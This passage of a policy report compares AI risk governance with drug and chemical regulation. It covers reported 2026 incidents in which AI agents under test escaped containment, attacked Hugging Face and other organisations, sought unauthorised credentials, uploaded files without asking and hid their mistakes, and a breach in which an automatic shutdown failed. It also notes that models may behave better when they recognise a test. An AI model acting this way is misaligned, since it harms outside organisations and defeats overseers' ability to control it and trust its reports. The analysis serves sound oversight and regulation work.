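That last step is still a plan. In a small trial, the AI model that assigns the scores gave the same scores when it repeated the task, but a model can be consistently wrong. Tempest-Walters acknowledges that using one opaque model to judge another is circular. Snow, Doll and Hill did not have this problem because they counted deaths, which nobody had to score.

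The method would also need major changes before it could be used for companion chatbots. It requires a body of evidence, an applicable policy and a responsible professional who can overrule the AI, and a teenager talking to a chatbot has no such professional.

Researchers studying chatbots would instead have to link records of use to hospital admissions and deaths, and compare users with similar non-users. Few current laws would provide this data. From July 2027, companies must report annually to California on matters such as how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean more distress, more users or better detection. One bill before Congress would order a four-year study of chatbots and children's mental health, but GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for only 21 months and changed several times. The study would have to record which version each child used,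 and some versions might disappear before researchers had enough data to judge them.

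## Containment failures and pauses at AI laboratories in 2026

Lawsuits over chatbots concern products that people were already using, but in 2026 models still being tested inside AI companies broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. Most public concern was about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers had issued many of the warnings themselves, and the known damage was still limited, so these incidents show how developers behave when warnings come before large-scale harm.

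### The safeguards on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments, a model's safeguards depend on how dangerous its abilities are. At the baseline level, which applied to earlier models, Anthropic trained them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guarded them against opportunistic theft. The next level, ASL-3, should withstand sophisticated attackers other than states.

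Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed this protection. It added the safeguards anyway, because the policy required them for any model that Anthropic had not shown to be well below the danger threshold. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical essay posted at the time, evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons.

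This is the opposite of the Kehoe rule, since Anthropic acted without waiting for proof of danger. But Anthropic reversed the burden of proof only for the safeguards, and it still released the model. The Hand formula supports the decision even if the risk was small, because the harm from a biological attack could vastly exceed the burden of the safeguards. We may never learn whether the alarm was false, because if nobody ever uses Claude to build a biological weapon, the reason could be that the model was not capable enough or that the safeguards worked.

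The essay mainly complained that Anthropic was weakening its commitments. It also pointed out that the United States had no binding rules for frontier models, so the company could rewrite the policy whenever it wished.

### Intrusions into outside systems

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that thousands of agents had left their closed test environment and hundreds had joined the attack. OpenAI moved to shut them down the same day.

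The agents had been in a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to see what they could do, as it explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents reached a limited amount of private data and that OpenAI called this the most severe incident of its kind so far.

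OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that on 23 July Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its tests, found signs that models had reached the internet, and suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic identified three intrusions by three different models, the earliest in April. It blamed a misunderstanding with an outside partner about how the tests were set up, and said the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise.

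Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions. With thalidomide, doctors who had no connection to the manufacturer could see the injuries and compare cases. Here the evidence was in Anthropic's files, which had contained the April intrusion for about three months before anyone at the company recognised it. Latency cannot explain that delay, because the harm was complete as soon as the model broke in.

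OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents. Kahn reports that some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and that agents in others leaked ChatGPT users' private images. The six incidents that OpenAI described on 16 September were mostly less dramatic. Models had hidden their mistakes, looked for login credentials they had no permission to use, and uploaded files to public websites without asking.

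### OpenAI's first pause

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. In late July it also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release.

OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company's largest planned training run was still on hold. As a second reason for caution, OpenAI cited preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company's safety policy calls "Critical".

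OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The new system covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models above a certain capability used tools. It added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitored. If it detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

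### The breach of 20 September

A month later, a model in training got limited internet access during an information-search task and queried a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

Sending questions to a chatbot does little damage, but judging the breach by that result would be outcome bias, because the shutdown would presumably have failed just as badly if the model had been attacking a hospital. The monitoring, however, worked quickly, and OpenAI had expanded it only that summer.

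OpenAI paused training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn concluded that the improvements made after July had been insufficient, and OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its controls. Kahn's criticism depends very little on hindsight. Before July, somebody at OpenAI might have underestimated how far agents could get, but by September the company had seen an attack by hundreds of them and had named containment as a problem it needed to fix.

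Together the two pauses lasted about 25 of the 73 days from 20 July to 1 October. They were a real sacrifice for OpenAI, which was racing its competitors, even though they did not stop all of its work and the first covered only some of its training.

Further measures followed:

- On 28 September, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described that standard as an aspiration.
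- On 23 October it announced that frontier models would have no live internet access during training, according to Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.
- On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also now reviews a model before staff can use it and again before release.

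The 35-second limit addresses the September failure, but the clock starts only when someone or something orders a halt, so the limit does not shorten the time people take to decide. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report on the November document, OpenAI conceded that it could not guarantee containment of more capable models and said it had delayed the GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet the safety standards.

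Anthropic may have paused training too. The only indication is OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary in an AI incident database. The summary mentions a temporary halt but gives no dates.

### How long action and disclosure took

The times in the table start from the incident where its date is known. For the Hugging Face attack they start from discovery, because the agents had left their test environment at some earlier time.

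| Incident | Date | Company action | Public disclosure | Time to action | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: earliest of three intrusions | April 2026 | 23 July, cyber evaluations suspended | By 31 July | About 3 months | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face attack | Discovered 20 July 2026 | 20 July, shutdown | By 23 July | Same day | 3 days at most |
| OpenAI: earliest of six lesser incidents | October 2025 at the latest | Unknown | 16 September 2026 | Unknown | At least 10 months |
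| OpenAI: September breach | 20 September 2026 | 20 September, run stopped and training paused | 25 September | Under 3 hours | 5 days |

Most of these delays are far shorter than those for the drugs and chemicals. Once the companies recognised a serious incident, they acted within hours and told the public within days. The long delays came before the companies recognised an incident or, for the lesser incidents, perhaps between recognising it and deciding that the public should know. Fried and Sabin give the date of the earliest of these incidents but not the date OpenAI found it.

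The table also makes the companies look better than they should, because it includes only incidents that someone discovered and made public. In September the research firm Transluce AI said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the 19th and 20th. Kahn reported that OpenAI had not answered questions about it, so this could be an undisclosed incident or a mistaken accusation.

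In future, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve third parties will generally take longer and have no fixed deadline, though they are the cases in which an agent is most likely to have harmed someone outside the company. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership, so OpenAI still makes the final decision.

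### The case that the warnings worked

On the favourable view, this is roughly how a laboratory should respond to an early warning. OpenAI found a dangerous failure, stopped valuable work, published what had happened and tightened its controls before a catastrophe occurred. When one of the new controls failed, the company stopped work again. Anthropic checked its own records because of a competitor's disclosure, a small example of an industry learning from an accident.

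No industry-wide standard required most of these disclosures. Kai Chen, an alignment research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was publishing the incidents voluntarily to help shape common standards. Chen also said that the industry had not solved alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed". Few makers of dangerous products have volunteered such an assessment while still selling those products.

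The incidents may also be weaker evidence of the dangers of AI than they appear. Many security experts thought that basic cybersecurity controls could have prevented many of them. The most serious happened during tests of hacking ability, some with safeguards deliberately reduced. Anthropic's models apparently did not distinguish the tests from the real world. If better isolation solves the problem, the incidents were ordinary accidents at an early stage of a technology.

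This argument is a weaker defence than it seems. If the controls were basic, the companies should have had them already, and it doesn't take hindsight to see that. Anyone testing whether agents can break into computers has an obvious reason to ask what happens if they break into the wrong one. Chen accepted part of this criticism, attributing the incidents both to inadequate security and to models improving faster than OpenAI had expected.

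If models keep improving faster than the people containing them expect, controls that are adequate today may soon be inadequate. The September breach is some evidence for this, but two failures at one company, one large and one small, are too few to establish a trend.

### Companies that warn and carry on

The less favourable view is that the companies' warnings have not changed what they mainly do. In a policy paper, OpenAI repeated its chief scientist's view that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution". In September it said that an upcoming model needed additional safeguards before launch (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails*, 2026). By November the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra, which shares a family name with the model whose hacking ability had worried OpenAI in August. OpenAI had added safeguards in the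 meantime, but the company itself decided that they were enough.

A pause is weak evidence of what a company will do later. The makers of leaded petrol suspended sales for about a year after the deaths of 1924 and then sold it for decades.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI development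 to go faster, according to the Center's newsletter *AISN #86* (November 2026).

The number and range of signatories show that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but not that its models are more dangerous than other companies'. The charge about February is more specific. Anthropic had promised to stop under certain conditions and then withdrew the promise, which confirms the earlier complaint that a voluntary policy lasts only as long as the company wants it to.

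The usual defence of not pausing is that a company that paused alone would let less careful competitors take the lead. This could well be true, but it would also be true for each of those competitors, so if every company relies on it, nobody stops. The argument is therefore a better excuse for a single company than for the lack of a common rule. OpenAI has drawn a similar conclusion and says it will push for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if its own models advance more slowly as a result.

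On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' statements that AI could threaten humanity.

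These statements make it hard for the companies to plead ignorance later. Under the Hand formula, an executive who publicly says there is a substantial chance of catastrophe has conceded that *P* × *L* is enormous. But a general fear about future AI does not show that a particular training run is dangerous, so a judge would need evidence about existing models. Using executives' candour as evidence against them may also teach others to keep quiet about dangers, as Grünenthal did about nerve damage.

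### The employees' fears

Most of the evidence needed to judge AI development is inside the companies. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

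"Many" could mean dozens of people or thousands, and the test results behind their fears are not public. But these people have seen more of the evidence than any outside critic, and some are arguing against their own financial interests. Their concerns are therefore a credible early warning, though outsiders need whistleblowers or independent tests to judge how serious the danger is.

OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Anthropic's point about internal models is a good one, because agents broke into Hugging Face and the three other organisations during tests, and not releasing those models would not have prevented the intrusions. Holding back a product, the main precaution in the history of drugs, may therefore come too late for some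 of the dangers of AI.

### The European Commission's planned investigations

The European Union's AI Act may give an outside authority some control over this stage. The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and by mid-October it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

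In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to anonymous sources cited by Bloomberg and relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales. The requests came less than three months after OpenAI's disclosure in July, and a formal investigation would open about five or six months after the disclosure.

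But the Commission may not have the power to act. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents got out during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the law covers such failures. American drug law had a comparable gap until 1962, which let Merrell give out samples of thalidomide without approval.

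## Proposals to approve AI models as medicines are approved

An American drug company may not sell a new medicine until the FDA has approved it. Researchers, politicians and some AI executives have proposed a similar rule for frontier models. This would be the most direct way to apply the lessons of drug failures to AI. The American system rests mainly on laws passed in 1938 and 1962. Each followed a drug disaster, but Congress was already debating a bill when the disaster became news.

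### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist, Harold Watkins, dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and smell, and began shipping it in early September.

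On 11 October doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the FDA then assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the elixir. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The rest killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

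Massengill could have foreseen the deaths, although its owner said otherwise. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and a few simple animal experiments would have confirmed it. But the law did not require any safety tests. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the company would have broken no law. It paid a fine of $26,100.

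A bill to replace the old law had been before Congress since June 1933. David Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft it, wrote in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. But the earlier versions might not have prevented the deaths, because they would have let the FDA seize a dangerous drug but not demand evidence of safety before sale. Cavers thought a comprehensive licensing system was politically impossible, and doubted that anyone could yet solve its scientific problems. The deaths hastened the law, but more importantly, they led Congress to add a section requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe.

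*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) found that officials and their allies turned the deaths into a case for the bill already before Congress, which became the 1938 Act. The usual account of such laws is that a tragedy outrages the public and politicians respond, but this story at first received limited news coverage. A review of Carpenter's later book in the magazine Asterisk says that most of the victims were African-American men, whom the press largely ignored. The Department of Agriculture's report to Congress instead highlighted a six-year-old white girl, Joan Nidiffer, and included her photograph and a letter from her mother to President Roosevelt. Many newspapers printed the picture. *Drugs that will take little lives* (Gaw, 2015) still describes the victims as mostly children, although two-thirds of those in The Scientist's count were adults.

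Other disasters have produced no comparable law. Dinitrophenol, a slimming drug, had killed and blinded people a few years before the elixir. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, suggest Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as more recent examples, and note that Congress created its acid rain programme in 1990 without a preceding crisis. An AI disaster alone may therefore not be enough to bring about good regulation. In 1938, Congress also had a detailed bill ready to amend and an agency that had just shown it could recall a poison.

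### The 1962 amendments and the trial phases

The 1938 Act set the 60-day limit under which Frances Kelsey reviewed thalidomide. By the summer of 1962, a reform bill that the FDA had helped draft was stalling in Congress. Senator Estes Kefauver's subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to *The Washington Post*, which published it in July. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and Congress passed the amendments to the Act in October.

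The new law extended the review period to 180 days, required the FDA's explicit approval and gave the agency authority over trials on patients. It also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Thalidomide was an odd argument for that requirement, since it was an effective sedative and the old law had kept it off the American market. DES would have been a better argument, because doctors kept prescribing it in pregnancy long after a trial had found no benefit.

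The FDA later codified the stages of testing. A company first submits results from laboratory and animal tests, and may start testing on people if the agency does not object within 30 days. The usual sequence is then:

1. **Phase 1:** 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can study its safety and find a suitable dose.
2. **Phase 2:** Up to several hundred patients take it, to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has.
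3. **Phase 3:** Several hundred to about 3,000 patients take part in larger trials, usually randomised against a placebo or an existing treatment.
4. **Phase 4:** After approval, the company and the FDA look for rarer or slower harms.

The company pays for the trials and bears the burden of proof throughout, which is the opposite of the Kehoe rule that kept leaded petrol on sale. Carpenter (2007), in *Reputation and Power*, argues that the power to keep a product off the market gives the FDA much more influence than its modest resources would suggest. The company cannot earn anything from the product until the agency is satisfied, so the agency does not need to catch it doing wrong.

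### From an "FDA for Algorithms" to "Certified Safe"

In 2017 the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for Algorithms", a new agency whose approval companies would need before using the most dangerous algorithms. Tutt compared complex drugs to algorithms whose workings are opaque. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that an agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability.

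The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, examined the FDA's methods in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommended that regulators review the most capable models throughout their development and use. At certain points, developers would need approval to continue, and they would have to supply the evidence of safety.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) was more doubtful about approving the models themselves. It found the FDA's approach most suitable for particular applications, such as a program that advises doctors, where a regulator can check whether the product does what its maker promises. For a general model, it may be impossible to list every potential harm in advance. The institute thought the FDA's greatest success was producing information, because companies had little reason to study how their drugs worked until an agency demanded it. It also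 wanted AI companies to prove the benefits they advertise, as drug companies have had to do since 1962.

The most detailed scheme for frontier models is *Certified Safe* (2024), which follows the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. It would apply to any model whose training used more computing power than a set threshold:

1. Before training, the company would need an authorisation covering the model's design, its expected capabilities and the security measures against theft.
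2. During training, the regulator would write a list of safety requirements, and the company would propose an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results.
4. If the model passed, the regulator would state how the company could deploy it and what safety measures must continue.

*Certified Safe* supports this choice with the record of American commercial aviation, which it says had only two fatalities from 2010 until the report was written. That record leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing. Approval protects people less when the regulator depends on the company to judge its own product, and an AI regulator could easily end up in that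 position, since most of the experts work for the developers.

### Where the American proposals stand

No American law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not let the state refuse a release. The European Union's AI Act does not require prior approval of general-purpose models either.

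The table sets out the main federal proposals. Congress had passed none of the bills by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Date | Government's power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | September 2025 | Could penalise companies that release advanced models without joining a testing programme | Introduced in the Senate |
| President Trump's executive order | June 2026 | None over release; asks for up to 30 days to assess a model | In force, but voluntary |
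| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | June 2026 | Audits of leading developers twice a year | Draft released |
| "Kill switch" bill (Lieu) | July 2026 | Could order a model shut down in certain emergencies | Announced in the House |
| Senate negotiators' bill (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | September 2026 | Could block the release of certain unsafe models | In negotiation, with no text published by mid-September |
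| Anthropic's draft bill | October 2026 | Could block a model that posed an imminent risk of large-scale harm | Shown privately to lawmakers |

The executive order is the only one of these in operation. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The FDA, by contrast, publishes its standards, so outsiders can at least argue about whether it applied them. The government's AI testing centre may also lack independence, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

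The Obernolte and Trahan draft would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The Senate negotiators' bill comes closest to drug approval. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a release. The senators had not decided how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

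Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The government would have to prove the risk in court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

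That puts the burden of proof on the government, as the early versions of the 1938 bill did. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed twice as many people as Anthropic's threshold requires, but nobody could have shown that it would before it went on sale, because nobody had tested it. The draft partly addresses this problem by having independent evaluators test models periodically and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Developers could pay these evaluators, as long as their pay did not depend on the results. Drug companies also pay for their own trials, but the FDA examines the evidence and decides whether to approve the drug.

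Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the Democrats' midterm victory had made strong AI legislation much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

### How well drug approval fits AI

The FDA approves a particular compound, and a company that changes the compound must apply again. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users, which shows why approving only the original version of a model would not be enough. Reviewing every update would be slow and would delay corrections to dangerous behaviour. For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA can partly avoid this problem by approving a plan for specified future changes together with the device. An AI regulator could do the same for minor updates and require new tests for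 larger ones. But a small change in training can have surprising effects, so the regulator could not judge an update by its size alone.

Drug companies also apply for approval of a stated use, such as treating arthritis. Doctors may legally prescribe the drug for other purposes, and about a fifth of American prescriptions are for such purposes, so even the FDA does not evaluate every use of a medicine. A general AI model has no main use for regulators to start from. They could still test it for a short list of severe dangers, as Anthropic's draft proposes. A short list would keep the task manageable but leave out most other harms, including the suicides and delusions that families blame on chatbots. AI Now's proposal to review AI applications would suit those harms better.

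A clinical trial gives patients a known dose and measures an outcome that the researchers chose beforehand. Using an AI model has no natural equivalent of a dose. *Certified Safe* uses computing power to decide which models to review, but concedes that this may be a poor way to tell dangerous models from safe ones. Most tests of frontier models measure what a model can do, while whether anyone gets hurt also depends on who uses it and what safeguards are in place. A test of hacking ability is therefore closer to a laboratory measurement of a drug's toxicity than to a phase 3 trial.

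Model tests have the large advantage of being cheap to repeat. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). A trial in which 3,000 patients suffer no serious side effect therefore cannot rule out one that affects 1 patient in 1,000. A developer could run a million tests of a model and, if none failed, put the limit at 3 in a million. This only holds if the tests resemble real use. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere.

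The largest difference between drugs and AI models is when the danger begins. An unapproved drug injures nobody while it sits in a warehouse, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems before release, when a rule covering only sales would not yet apply. American drug law, however, has regulated testing as well as sales since 1962. The AI equivalent of permission to start testing a drug on people would be permission to start a large training run, and *Certified Safe* includes such a step. It also lists unauthorised use inside the company among the main difficulties, because a regulator can see a product on sale much more easily than one running on a company's own computers.

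Lorica, who is generally sceptical of new AI regulation, says in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) that requiring tests of internal models before companies use them to build their successors is more practical than banning self-improving AI. Lorica also asks who would set the criteria and decide that a model was safe enough, which supporters of approval have not fully answered. The FDA can usually compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not, but there is no agreed measure of whether a model is safe to train.

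### The cost of delay

Approval also causes deaths when it delays a good drug. The best-known estimate is in the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the United States before the 1962 amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used data from the earlier years, mainly on the size of the drug market, to predict how many would have appeared without the amendments, and attributed the shortfall to them. He concluded that patients were worse off by the equivalent of a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases, even after counting the money they saved by not buying ineffective drugs.

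Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun falling before 1962. Research productivity also fell in Britain, though by less than in the United States, so the amendments probably explain only part of the decline. The count also gives every new drug equal weight, and some of the missing drugs were probably ineffective ones the law was meant to keep out. The FDA had older drugs reviewed under the new standard and eventually judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Peltzman valued drugs by what people would pay for them, which is a doubtful measure when doctors and patients can be wrong about what works, as they were about DES.

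These criticisms reduce the estimate, but delaying drugs still harms patients. A death from waiting for a drug is as bad as a death from a harmful drug, though it is much harder to identify the patient who died waiting and blame an official. In the 1980s, people with AIDS drew attention to the harm from delay by demanding access to experimental treatments, and the FDA created faster routes to approval.

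AI Now quotes critics Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who argue that licensing would cause technological stagnation and weaken America's position in computing. Delay may be especially harmful for AI, because a 180-day review could last longer than a model stays the newest on the market. Delay might also favour the largest companies, which can best afford to wait.

The Hand formula can include these costs by treating the cost of the delay, *D*, as the burden. A review is then worthwhile if *P* × *s* × *L* > *D*, where *P* is the probability of disaster without the review, *s* is the share of disasters the review would prevent, and *L* is the loss from a disaster. Suppose a 30-day review costs $500 million and would prevent half of disasters. For a loss of $1 billion, the review would break even only if disaster were certain without it. For a loss of $100 billion, a probability above 1% would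 justify it. These figures are invented, but they suggest that approval makes most sense for catastrophic risks and that other rules would be better for smaller ones.

Supporters reply that so few companies can afford to train frontier models that a regulator would have few to review. They also argue that approval can help an industry. The former FDA employee who reviewed Carpenter's book for Asterisk accepts that the agency has sometimes been too slow and too cautious, but credits it with making randomised trials standard. The agency has also become one of the fastest drug regulators in the world, partly because companies' fees pay for more reviewers. AI Now warns that such fees can make a regulator answerable to the industry, and the Vioxx case shows that approval does not guarantee a quick response to later evidence of harm.

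*Certified Safe* accepts that an AI regulator could not yet copy the FDA's trial system, because scientists have not developed equally reliable tests for models. Its most urgent recommendations are to improve the tests, begin defining when a model is ready for release and find better ways to track the computing power used in training, so that an approval system could work later.

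## Where AI development differs from the chemical and drug cases

The table compares the main harms described so far. It leaves out false alarms, such as the one over Bendectin and birth defects.

| Case | Latency | Recognition lag | Response lag | Foretold before wide use? | Who held the evidence | Could anyone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide: nerve damage | Months | About 3½ years | 19 months | No | Doctors and the manufacturer | Yes |
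| Thalidomide: birth defects | About 8 months | About 4 years | 5 months | No | Doctors | Yes, within weeks |
| DES: cancer in daughters | About 20 years | 24 years | 7 months | Only a general suspicion of cancer | Hospital doctors | Yes, but too late for daughters already exposed |
| Leaded petrol | Years | About 55 years | 51 years | Yes | Mostly the makers, until the 1960s | The fuel, but not the lead already spread |
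| CFCs, all uses | Decades | About 55 years | 13 years | No | University and government scientists | The products, but not the gas already in the air |
| Vioxx: heart attacks | Months | About 5 years | 4½ years | Only as a possibility | Merck and the FDA | Yes, within a week |
| GPT-4o: flattering update | None | Days | 3 days | Yes | Users and OpenAI | Yes, within days |
| ChatGPT: delusions | Unknown | Not yet generally accepted | 26 months | In general terms | Users, families and OpenAI | Yes, though some users may suffer |
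| AI agents: break-ins | None | 2 to 3 months | Same day, but a control failed in September | Yes | OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes |

The response lag for Vioxx starts from the VIGOR results. The break-ins happened before release, so their recognition lag starts from the first known incident. Anthropic's first incident was in April 2026, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes inside OpenAI to May. Both companies recognised the problem in July.

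AI compares well in the table's lag columns, partly because it is new. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so a harm that took as long to appear as those from DES would not show up until the 2040s.

### How quickly models change

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their ability by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would grow roughly tenfold in a year and a thousandfold in three years, which is about the length of the trial that ended sales of Vioxx.

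AI may be improving more slowly in ordinary work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's tests were 33 times as long as the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap with OpenAI stayed at 33 times, AI's performance in real work would be about 18 months behind its performance on the tests but would improve just as fast. Naam thinks the gap is growing, though the OpenAI data on this run only from June to October.

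Developers also replace models quickly, so a three-year study of an AI model will usually describe something that people can no longer buy. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Even GPT-4o, which users fought to keep, was in ChatGPT for only 21 months. Merck, by contrast, sold the same compound for more than five years, so a trial result from any of those years applied to the tablets in pharmacies at the time.

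This is a strong reason not to wait for conclusive evidence about each model, since it would come too late to protect that model's users. It also means that critics cannot condemn a new model merely because an old one was harmful, though evidence of safety goes out of date just as fast as evidence of harm.

Findings about how companies train their models can also apply to later models. In 2023 Sharma's team described how training on people's ratings could teach a model to flatter. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model released after that paper, went wrong in much the same way. The finding still applied because the same cause, training on people's ratings, was present in both cases, which is Hesse's condition for a useful analogy.

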